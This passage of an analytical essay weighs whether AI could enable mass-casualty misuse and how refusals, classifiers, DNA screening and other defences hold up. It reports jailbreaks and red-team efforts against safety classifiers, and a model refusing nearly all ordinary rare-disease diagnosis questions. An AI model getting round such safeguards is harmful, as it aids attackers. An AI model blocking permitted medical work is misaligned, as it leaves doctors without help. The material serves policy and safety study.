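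A trial of this size also can't detect small absolute effects, which matter most to the argument from a small harmful fraction. If AI enabled one extra novice in 100 to complete the core tasks, it would have added less than one completion to this trial. Among the 20 million STEM graduates in Righetti's estimates, the same effect would add 200,000 people. Finding "no significant difference" among 153 people therefore doesn't rule out that AI would enable many more people to complete the tasks in a population of millions, though completing them is far from being able to carry out an attack.

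### Easier and harder than real life

The trial was easier than a real attempt in several ways. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they divided the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified, so participants didn't have to combine the steps into a single project. The completion rates of 5 to 7 per cent are therefore not estimates of how many novices could make a biological weapon.

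In other ways the trial was harder than a real attempt would be. The sessions added up to 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, and participants couldn't study the tasks at home or ask another person for help. A determined attacker could take a year, and could learn to use AI better than students who had taken a four-hour course. METR adds that other developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful, so a trial held soon after the model's release can underestimate what people will eventually do with it.

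METR still values the trial, partly because it showed how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. If a later trial finds that AI adds, say, 15 percentage points, researchers can compare that gain with that baseline.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

The details of the trial only partly support the tacit-knowledge objection, although many readers took the trial as support for it. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging the cells' health by eye, skills people usually learn from a mentor. Yet 55 per cent of the novices without AI managed it. The participants did much worse at assembling DNA, where they first had to work out which materials they needed.

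The models often gave wrong answers at that stage. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A trained biologist might have noticed the errors, but most novices didn't know enough to.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They found that the original study had overestimated how many people got past the planning stage of the DNA task. The study had counted 56 of the 60 participants who requested any materials as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

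The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been 41 per cent (12 of 29) rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56). If all 60 had received correct advice and then succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who chose correctly may have been the more able participants. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed at the practical stage anyway.

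They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. If so, one cause of the novices' failure has become weaker, and a new trial could find more uplift. But better answers to old questions don't show that novices would act on them correctly. By October 2026 nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. METR reports that the 2025 trial cost 1.9 million dollars and took a team of four more than a year, and that four new leading models came out while it was running.

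### What newer models still get wrong

Tests of AI agents on real laboratory records give some idea of what has changed since 2025. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) has 20 tasks built from past projects in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent saw the records that existed when scientists had to make a decision, then chose the next experiment. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria, and three others met 18 to 30 per cent.

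The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge. Needing a hint is a bigger problem for a novice, who wouldn't know what hint to give, than for an expert. The scoring may be a little harsh, though, because it rewards agreement with the laboratory's decision, and another choice might have been equally sensible.

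OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI points out that existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, and so may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous pictures of everyday work. A high score on those tests may therefore overstate how much a model would help someone whose experiment had gone wrong.

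Robots could reduce the need for manual laboratory skill. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments and an automated laboratory carried them out. Over six months, the project reduced the cost of making a harmless protein from $698 to $422 a gram. But people at OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks chose the problem and set the limits, and human improvements to the materials contributed to the largest gain. An attacker would also need access to such a laboratory, whose owners could notice what it was making.

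### Novices and experts

Help for novices and help for experts create different risks. AI that helps novices increases the number of people who could attempt an attack with some chance of success, most likely using a known agent. AI that helps experts adds few potential attackers, but it makes each expert more likely to succeed and might let them create something worse than any known agent. This is why Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons.

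Either risk could be larger, depending on where AI helps most. At Righetti's present rates, STEM graduates would make about 0.6 attempts a year and laboratory biologists with doctorates about 0.045. As an invented example, if one in 1,000 of the graduates' attempts and one in 20 of the biologists' would succeed, doubling both success rates would add nearly four times as many successes among the biologists. But if AI raised the graduates' success rate tenfold and only doubled the biologists', the graduates would account for most of the increase.

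The trial by Hong and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about experts. A trained virologist can recognise a wrong answer, ask a better question and carry out a good suggestion, so the errors that stopped the novices might delay an expert by only an afternoon. Experts have less to gain from basic help because they already know much of the information a model could provide, but the written trials suggest that their gains can still be large.

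Nobody appears to have published a trial measuring how much AI helps experts in a physical laboratory. METR explains that such trials would be much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success at novel research is difficult to define, and research that could help an attacker needs stricter oversight.

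## Which misuses could reach nuclear scale?

AI help can lead to nuclear-scale harm only if the weapon could kill 100,000 people. A nuclear explosion in a city could, but no AI model can supply the material for one. A contagious disease could too, and people who want to use one as a weapon mostly lack expertise, which AI might provide. Dirty bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks can do great damage, but a single attack of these kinds is unlikely to kill that many people.

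| Misuse | Deaths from one success | Spreads by itself? | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | Hundreds of thousands | No | Physical: fissile material |
| Dirty bomb | Few, if any | No | Physical: radioactive material |
| Chemical attack | Probably far below 100,000 | No | Physical: making and spreading enough |
| Contagious biological agent | Possibly millions | Yes | Knowledge: practical biology |
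| Cyberattack | Few, mostly indirect | Software can | Knowledge: hacking skill |

### The material for a bomb

In one scenario in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), a terrorist nuclear attack on an American city kills more than half a million people. Producing the plutonium or highly enriched uranium for such a bomb takes large industrial plants, which the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) concludes are beyond the reach of non-state groups. Bunn (2021), in *Uranium enrichment, proliferation, safeguards*, estimates that producing the material took more than 90 per cent of the effort in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear bombs.

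Terrorists would therefore have to steal or buy the material. The world had about 1,250 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 550 tonnes of separated plutonium in 2022, and 22 countries hold at least a kilogram of either. Bunn warns that the theft of 0.01 per cent of the world stockpile could cause a global catastrophe. Thieves have occasionally taken kilogram quantities, and the known thefts involved insiders. The National Academies cite a nuclear security index that showed conditions worsening after 2020 in the countries that matter most.

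Knowledge becomes more important once a group has the material. Both Bunn and the National Academies think a capable group might then build a crude bomb. AI advice could improve its chances, but it wouldn't increase the number of groups with material. Suppose some group obtains enough material once a century on average, and has a 30 per cent chance of turning it into a working bomb. If AI advice made success certain, the expected rate would rise from about one bomb every 330 years to one every 100 years.

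That would be a serious increase, but it would be just as large whether a thousand people or a billion had the AI. The argument from a small harmful fraction depends on risk growing with the number of users, so it hardly applies to nuclear weapons while fissile material stays scarce. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, ordinary people can destroy cities only because they don't need scarce material.

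### Harm that stops with the people exposed

A dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, is far easier to make than a nuclear weapon, but Bunn expects it would kill few people, if any. He puts the disruption and clean-up costs at tens of billions of dollars, which is below Saeri and colleagues' threshold for a catastrophic financial loss. Sabotage of a nuclear plant could cause an accident on the scale of Fukushima or worse, but he thinks it would be difficult.

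Chemical weapons can kill more people, and Danzig noted that chemical knowledge is easier to pass on than biological knowledge, so AI advice could be useful to a chemical attacker. But a chemical harms only the people it reaches. To kill a thousand times as many people, an attacker would need far more of it and would need to spread it over a much larger area, and a larger operation gives suppliers, neighbours and police more chances to notice. Even Aum Shinrikyo, with its trained chemists, killed only about 20 people with sarin.

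Anthrax has a similar limit because it doesn't normally pass from person to person. It can kill in much smaller quantities than most chemicals, so the possible death toll is higher, but it still depends on how many people the attacker exposes.

### When an infection does the work

With a contagious agent, the people the attacker infects go on to infect others. The reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects. If that number is two, ten initial infections lead to about 1.3 million new infections in the 17th round of transmission. If the attacker infected 1,000 people at the start, there would be about a million new infections in the tenth round. Infecting a hundred times as many people at the start therefore brings a similar outcome only about seven rounds sooner.

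If the reproduction number is 0.5, ten initial infections lead to only ten more in total, and 1,000 lead to another 1,000, so the harm is again proportional to the attacker's effort. Whether the agent spreads matters far more than how much of it the attacker releases, so the harm could range from almost none to a pandemic, depending on how well the agent is made. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour, so the doubling can't go on indefinitely.

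Diseases can reach nuclear scale without anyone directing them. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. About 25 of them killed more than 200,000. This share isn't the probability that a biological attack would kill that many, because the list leaves out outbreaks that died away early, and many of the victims lived before modern medicine. But the record supports the scale premise for an agent that spreads well.

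The barrier to making biological weapons is mostly knowledge. Amodei writes that advances in molecular biology have made the materials easier to obtain, but the work still takes enormous expertise. He also points out that a biological agent spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across whole populations.

How hard the work would be with AI is still in dispute. In a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey argue that experts overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can learn difficult laboratory work, but it may not apply to work with living organisms. Danzig contrasts chemistry, where a person can follow a recipe, with growing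 bacteria, which requires a feel for the process.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a better example for the doubters. It had about 9,000 scientists at its height, yet a weapons expert quoted in *Exaggerating the risks* concludes that in 20 years it didn't produce a weapon that would have changed the outcome of even one battle. The programme shows how hard this work is, even for a state with huge resources. It is weaker evidence about the possible death toll, because someone who wants everybody to die doesn't need a weapon that can be aimed and controlled, as an army does.

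### Cyberattacks

The ability premise is easiest to support for cyberattacks. An attacker needs no rare material, and an AI model can do much of the work itself instead of advising a novice who might do it badly. The objection that a chatbot can't teach manual skills therefore has little force here. Attackers already use AI for espionage, and Amodei expects it to become the main way to conduct cyberattacks.

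He still ranks biology far above cyberattacks as a danger, because he thinks cyberattacks are less deadly and defenders have a better chance of keeping pace with them if they invest enough. The AI espionage he describes doesn't contradict this ranking, since it is good evidence that a model can break into computers but doesn't show that a break-in can kill 100,000 people.

When a cyberattack kills people, it usually does so by stopping a service they depend on, such as a hospital or an electricity supply. The death toll would depend on how long the service was down and how well staff could manage without it. To reach nuclear scale, an attack would probably have to disable essential services across a large area for weeks or months, and no known cyberattack has come close. Like a pathogen, malicious software can copy itself, so a small effort can cause widespread damage. But engineers can limit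 the damage by disconnecting and restoring computers.

Cyberattacks may be more dangerous for what they give access to than for the damage they do directly. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that even the most damaging cyberattacks wouldn't come close to causing human extinction, but that an intrusion could give a group the information it needs for a biological weapon or trigger the release of a state's nuclear weapons. A group that stole biological information would still have to do the laboratory work, whereas one that gained control of existing warheads wouldn't need to obtain fissile material. 80,000 Hours doesn't estimate how likely either outcome is.

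### Why the average attack is a poor guide

Most terrorist attacks kill few people, but a small number of very large attacks account for much of the total death toll. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied 9,101 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2006. The average attack killed 4.35 people. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749, more than 600 times the average and about 7 per cent of all deaths in the data. Only 6 per cent of the attacks killed 12 people or more, but their fitted curve implies that these caused over half of the deaths.

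Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. Clauset and Young, in *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, had already found that the severity of attacks roughly follows a power law. In the 2007 data, the chance that an attack kills at least x people is proportional to x^−1.38 for x above about 12. Attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are about 24 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 100. Clauset and colleagues calculate that if the heights of Americans followed a power law with about the same average as now, nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

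The average from such data can be far too low if the record doesn't yet contain an extreme event, and it can depend almost entirely on one event. The database has only 19 chemical or biological attacks, which killed or injured an average of 274 people. The Tokyo subway attack accounts for about 96 per cent of these casualties, and without it the average falls to 11. Clauset and colleagues also warn that the database's figure for Tokyo is too high.

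Standard forecasting methods can completely miss the rare, most extreme events. When Clauset and colleagues adapted an existing model of where terrorism occurs to predict the number of deaths, it predicted fewer than ten for every attack.

Epidemics vary even more. The average death toll in Cirillo and Taleb's list of 72 epidemics is 4.9 million, about 64 times the median of 76,000. They argue that this average is too low because 72 events are unlikely to include the worst that could happen, and their corrected estimate is about 7 million. The risk from contagious agents therefore comes mainly from rare, extreme outcomes. A long series of failed or minor biological attacks would be good evidence that success is rare, but weak evidence about how many people a successful attack would kill.

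### Beyond the largest event on record

Using the whole curve instead of the average avoids this mistake, but if the curve has to extend beyond the data, the result depends on which kind of curve is chosen. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, fitted three kinds of curve to the larger attacks among 13,274 deadly ones from 1968 to 2007, leaving out the 2001 attack on New York. They then calculated how likely an attack of at least that size had been during those 40 years. The power law gave 30 to 35 per cent, a stretched exponential 19 per cent and a log-normal curve 11 per cent. The last two fall faster than a power law at the extremes, but the data couldn't show which curve was right.

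The estimates also depend on how many attacks happen. Clauset and Woodard forecast the chance of at least one attack of that size somewhere in the world between 2012 and 2021:

| Deadly attacks a year | Log-normal | Stretched exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 19% | 31% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 82% | 94% |

These forecasts concern attacks of a size that had already occurred once, while a nuclear-scale attack would kill at least 36 times as many people. Extending the power law that far gives a chance of roughly a quarter of one per cent over the whole 40-year period, but this estimate is very unreliable. It is based mostly on attacks with explosives or firearms, which are very unlikely to kill 100,000 people at once, so the real curve for those weapons must fall more steeply at some point. A contagious agent could follow a completely different curve,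 and there have been far too few biological attacks to estimate it.

The same uncertainty affects epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb found that deaths in 72 epidemics appear to follow a power law with an infinite average. That is impossible for a finite population, so they capped the possible toll at the world's population. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same epidemics and found that a log-normal curve, which has a finite average, could explain them equally well.

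Estimates beyond the range of the data depend heavily on the choice of curve. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) calculates the expected final death toll from COVID-19, given that it had already killed a million people. The log-normal curve gives about 109 million and the power law gives infinity. The paper calls the exercise purely mathematical and the first answer exaggeratedly large. An estimate of the probability of a billion deaths from a single curve therefore mostly reflects which curve was chosen.

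However, doubts about extrapolation don't justify assuming that nothing worse than the past can happen. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) gives the example of a forecaster in 1864 who relied on history alone. No American president had been assassinated by then, so he would have expected none to be assassinated in the next 40 years, but three were.

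### Millions of deaths and human extinction

Extinction would mean more than eight billion deaths, about 80,000 times the lower limit of nuclear-scale harm. Evidence that an attack could kill a million people is therefore not evidence that it could kill everyone.

In *Exaggerating the risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects to Toby Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics have a one-in-30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe (extinction or permanent collapse) by 2100. Thorstad argues that Ord supports the figure mainly with facts that sceptics already accept, such as accidental releases from laboratories and the size of the Soviet programme. He cites a thousand-page report for the US government on research that makes pathogens more dangerous, which modelled no death toll higher than 80 million. He also cites the fossil record, which has only one confirmed case of a disease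 wiping out a mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island.

One reader replied that Ord's estimate runs to the end of the century, and that amateur biology may be much more dangerous in 2085 than it was in 2023. This is a fair point about the limits of past evidence, but it doesn't supply the missing argument for Ord's figure of one in 30. Thorstad's evidence also gives little reassurance about mass death, because a toll of 80 million would be about 1 per cent of humanity but 800 times the lower limit of nuclear-scale harm.

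Thorstad also quotes a study by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues that bears more directly on the scale premise. They expect a bioterrorist to use a poor strain and a crude method of release, and to cause far fewer casualties than the usual scenarios assume. Aum's record fits this. But Jefferson and her colleagues' reasoning depends on the attacker having limited skill, so it would weaken if AI supplied the skill.

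In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND describes his team's study of whether AI itself could cause human extinction. The team judged that detonating all of the world's nuclear warheads, of which there are more than 12,000, would probably leave survivors. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team still considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but only if the AI could also reach communities that isolated themselves. A human attacker would also have to reach those communities, and would have to survive long enough to do so.

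Mirror life could become an exception to the limits of known diseases. The molecules of living things have a particular handedness, and a mirror organism would be built from their mirror images. In 2024 a group of scientists warned that existing organisms might be unable to break down mirror bacteria, which could then spread unchecked. Amodei describes a worst case in which they destroy all life on Earth. According to the report that accompanied the warning, scientists could plausibly create such bacteria within one to a few decades, though both their feasibility and their effects remain very uncertain. Writing in January 2026, Amodei thinks AI might shorten that time and help someone create them, but only if it is far more capable than the models of that date.

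## Can safeguards and defences break the chain?

An attacker who wants to cause an epidemic with AI's help has to get that help from a model, obtain biological material, avoid the police and release an agent that spreads faster than health services can respond. Defenders can stop a given attack by blocking any one of these steps. But the weak-defence premise is about large numbers of attackers, and the defences have to stop every one of them. Outsiders have tested two of these defences, AI safeguards and the screening of DNA orders, and got past both.

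| Point in the chain | Defence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model for help | Refusals, classifiers, account checks | No control over open-weight models |
| Obtaining genetic material | Screening of DNA orders and customers | Voluntary for many buyers |
| Preparing the attack | Police and intelligence work | Lone attackers give few signs |
| First infections | Disease monitoring, clean air | Must be in place beforehand |
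| Epidemic | Vaccines, treatment, protective equipment | Slow to organise |

### Refusals, classifiers and persistence

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Amodei accepts that users can jailbreak any model, meaning they can get round this training. In mid-2025 Anthropic therefore added a second safeguard, a separate program called a classifier that checks conversations and blocks those about biological weapons.

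Classifiers have improved quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent for its predecessor. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the new safeguards. None found a single method that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as those from a model without safeguards. However, experts outside the main testing programme did find such methods for an intermediate version, after considerable effort. Cunningham, Wei and their colleagues all work at Anthropic and were evaluating their own company's product.

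The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, gives a more independent view. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they examined. But finding one for biological misuse took 40 times longer in one model than in another released six months earlier. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. Several hours of work would put off a casual user but would be a small obstacle for someone prepared to spend months on an attack. AISI's testers are experts, though, and a novice might need far longer or never succeed.

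Persistence matters because a filter has to work every time. If it stops 99 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. Real filters can be much stronger. Cunningham and colleagues' testers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 queries to the intermediate version, or one per 114,000, compared with one per 53,000 for the older system. A weakness counted as serious if it produced answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as complete as an unprotected model's answer.

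These rates don't give the chance that a particular attacker would succeed. People learn from failed attempts, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. Attackers can also share a method that works, and the filter then fails against all of them until the developer repairs it, as with the shared barrier in the earlier arithmetic.

Each blocked attempt also gives the defender a chance to notice the attacker. Suppose the company combines the 99 per cent filter with account checks, and each blocked attempt has a 10 per cent chance of getting the person permanently excluded. The chance of ever getting through is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099), or about 9 per cent, however long the person keeps trying. Without exclusion, it would approach 100 per cent. The benefit depends on recognising people who come back, so the company has a reason to check who its customers are as well as what they ask.

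Safeguards also cost money. Amodei says classifiers account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and he worries that companies will drop them to save money, since no rule requires them. Protection already varies a great deal between companies, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort and money each company has put into its defences. An attacker who can choose between services will prefer the least protected one that is capable enough, so the weakest safeguards matter more than the average.

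### Finding 120 people among 1.2 billion

Suppose an AI service has 1.2 billion weekly users and one in ten million of them, or 120 people, is planning mass murder. A test that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless users would flag about 1.2 million of them. Even if the test caught all 120 planners, only about one flagged person in 10,000 would be a planner. Investigators who could examine 1,000 people a day would need more than three years to check everyone flagged.

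A second test can make the search manageable. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless people and catches 90 per cent of planners, it would leave 1,200 harmless people and 108 planners, or about one planner in every 12 people. But this works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. A second program that reads the same conversations would probably flag the same virology students. A record of DNA orders would be more useful, because it provides different information.

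The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the company does in response to an alarm. Wrongly blocking an answer is a nuisance to a student, while wrongly reporting the student to the police could do serious harm. A company can therefore use a sensitive test to block answers, but it needs much stronger evidence before it reports anyone.

Even blocking can do harm if the false alarms fall mainly on people doing useful work. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 eight sets of ordinary biomedical questions. It refused between 8.0 and 99.4 per cent of the questions in six of the sets, and the preprint's totals imply that it refused none in the other two. Two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused hardly any. Fable 5 refused most often on a test of rare-disease diagnosis, rejecting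 1,115 of 1,122 cases, many of them involving inherited metabolic disorders in children.

The refusals seemed to come from a filter on the model's output, but Okonkwo and colleagues could not establish why it blocked these questions. Their results don't contradict the 0.05 per cent in Cunningham and colleagues' study, which covered all traffic on a different system. Most people never ask an AI about metabolic disease, so a filter can have a very low overall rate of false alarms and still make the AI almost useless to some doctors.

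### Models that nobody supervises

None of these safeguards gives a developer much control over open-weight models. When people run a model on their own computers, the developer can't monitor it with a classifier or cut off access by closing an account, and it can't recall copies already downloaded. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that small teams with access to a model's parameters can cheaply remove its trained refusals. Some measures, such as making a model unlearn a dangerous subject, are harder to reverse. Transformer reports that AISI considers open-weight models "particularly hard to safeguard against misuse" and has seen less progress in safeguarding them.

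The safeguards on closed models therefore protect the public from a dangerous capability mainly until an open-weight model has it too. If open-weight models were six months behind, even perfect safeguards on every closed model would gain only six months. That time could still be valuable if governments used it to prepare other defences. But six months would be too short to put the American government's latest DNA-screening policy fully into effect, since the government allowed about 11 months for that.

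The lag has to be measured for the capability that matters. Open-weight models could be close behind in programming or computer security but much further behind in biology, for example if their developers left biological data out of training. The reverse is also possible if somebody trains an open-weight model specifically for biology. The lag in general ability or in cyberattacks is therefore weak evidence about biological weapons.

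Keeping the best models closed would not preserve the lag for ever, because training a model of a given quality gets cheaper over time. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least 4.6 million dollars in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They also cite an estimate that, by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3. As more organisations become able to train a dangerous model, the chance grows that one of them will release it without safeguards or let someone steal it.

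### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can buy made-to-order DNA from specialised companies, many of which check whether an order matches a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate need for it. This screening could stop an attacker regardless of where they got their advice, including from an open-weight model.

*Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) reports that 36 of 38 providers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus's sequence. The fragments were legal and individually harmless, and no company supplied a complete virus, so Amodei makes the result sound slightly worse than it was when he writes that the 36 filled an order containing the virus's sequence. Together, though, the fragments would have been enough for a skilled person to produce the virus. The customer had no published work in molecular biology,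 yet only one of the 36 companies asked for proof of authorisation. That request concerned ricin, a poison, and the same company shipped influenza fragments without comment.

Several of the 36 companies that shipped the sequences told Edison and colleagues afterwards that they had detected them but filled the order because it was legal. They added that they couldn't demand proof for such orders without losing customers to less careful competitors. For most of the others, the researchers could not tell whether the company had missed the sequences or had detected them and shipped anyway.

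The test also covered only part of the chain. An attacker would still have to produce an infectious virus, which is harder than obtaining the DNA. Edison and colleagues think this particular virus is unlikely to cause a pandemic today because people have some immunity from related strains. Even so, they calculate that a 10 per cent chance of a new pandemic would mean several million expected deaths.

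Because most of the companies faced the same incentives, a change in the law could improve screening at many of them at once. Edison and colleagues found some evidence of this in France, which regulates certain DNA fragments. After the French rules became widely known in 2024, use of screening tools rose markedly among companies that served French researchers, including some that had earlier declined free tools.

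On 5 November 2026, the United States introduced a DNA screening policy that covers only federally funded life-science research. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes it. Anyone who receives federal money for such research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, use screening software that a government agency has tested, and keep records for at least eight years. Flagged orders will go to federal authorities such as the FBI. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

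The policy doesn't apply to private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal research money, so it doesn't directly cover the lone attacker, who is the argument's main concern. A supplier that serves both federally funded and other customers may choose to screen them all, but NTI notes that it isn't required to.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, gives three specialists' views of the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubts that the agency in charge will get enough money. Kevin Esvelt, who co-wrote the 36-company study, welcomes the policy but thinks some of its wording is vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it applies only in the United States and doesn't cover DNA-making machines already in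 use. She adds that a pathogen can be altered without ordering its DNA.

A bill before Congress, S. 3741, would close the largest gap. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene-synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. The House has a related bill, and neither had become law by mid-November 2026.

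Compulsory screening has unusual support. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published in June, called for it and was signed by scientists, security experts and former White House officials. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, a DNA company executive, calls for national rules too. Careful companies would gain from a law that imposed the same costs on their competitors, but that doesn't make their complaint about the present system wrong. Gammack also warns that AI may design sequences that don't resemble any known threat, so a law would need better screening technology to go with it.

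Screening in other countries matters because DNA is easy to ship. Edison and colleagues did not test Chinese companies, which have 40 per cent of the world market according to an estimate they cite. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, notes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American laboratories.

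Even an ambitious target for screening would leave gaps. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets out the goal of having more than 80 per cent of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. If exactly 80 per cent did, a buyer who approached five suppliers at random would have a 67 per cent chance of reaching at least one that didn't. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep outsiders from knowing which suppliers might let an order through. If the suppliers that screen also report suspicious orders, as the new American policy requires of certified suppliers, a buyer who keeps trying risks exposure.

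### When layers fail together

Suppose that AI safeguards, DNA screening and the police each stop 90 per cent of attackers. If their failures are unrelated, only one attacker in 1,000 gets past all three. If the attackers who get past one layer also get past the others, the figure is one in ten, and the second and third layers add no protection.

The truth is probably in between, because a skilled and patient person is better at getting past every layer. Suppose that 5 per cent of attackers are skilled and have an 80 per cent chance of getting past each layer, while the rest have about a 6 per cent chance. Each layer still stops 90 per cent of attackers on average, but about one in 39 gets past all three, and nearly all of these are skilled.

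A model's refusals, its classifier and the company's account checks could all become irrelevant together if the attacker uses an open-weight model, in which case they count as a single layer. DNA screening is more valuable than another filter on the same model because it can work even when all the AI safeguards have failed. Amodei calls screening a complement to AI safeguards, not a substitute for them.

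Police work also offers protection, but capable lone attackers are hard to catch. Kaczynski evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. The long delay between a lone attacker's first preparations and his arrest gives investigators time, but only if something draws their attention to the right person. Reports of suspicious DNA orders could do that far better than a list of a million people whose chatbot conversations were flagged as worrying.

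### After the release

Defences can still save many lives after an attacker has released a contagious agent. Amodei lists monitoring for early detection, rapid vaccine development, better protective equipment and cleaner air, including air disinfected with a kind of ultraviolet light called far-UVC. He doesn't estimate how well any of these would work against an attack, but we can calculate what they would have to achieve.

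To make an epidemic shrink, defences must prevent more than half of transmissions if the reproduction number is two, and more than three quarters if it is four. Smaller reductions also help. In the earlier example, 1,000 initial infections led to about a million new ones in the tenth round. Preventing a quarter of transmissions would lower the reproduction number from two to 1.5, and the tenth round would then have about 58,000 new infections, 94 per cent fewer.

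Clean air works even before anyone notices the outbreak. Vaccination and treatment usually begin only after doctors have identified the disease, so they benefit most from early detection. If infections double each round, detecting the outbreak three rounds sooner means starting with an eighth as many new cases.

COVID-19 shows how much damage can happen before a vaccine is ready. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020. In December, Britain authorised the first vaccine backed by results from a large trial. By then, the official worldwide death toll was about 1.5 million. The vaccine was developed extremely fast by earlier standards, but too slowly to prevent nuclear-scale harm.

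### Does biology favour the attacker?

Because an infection spreads by itself, Amodei expects most of the damage to occur before people can organise a response. He therefore regards prevention as the main defence for now, though he accepts that better technology could change this.

Whether attack or defence has the advantage may also depend on how much both sides invest, as Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment on both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

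For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, an attacker and a defender search for them independently and equally well, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

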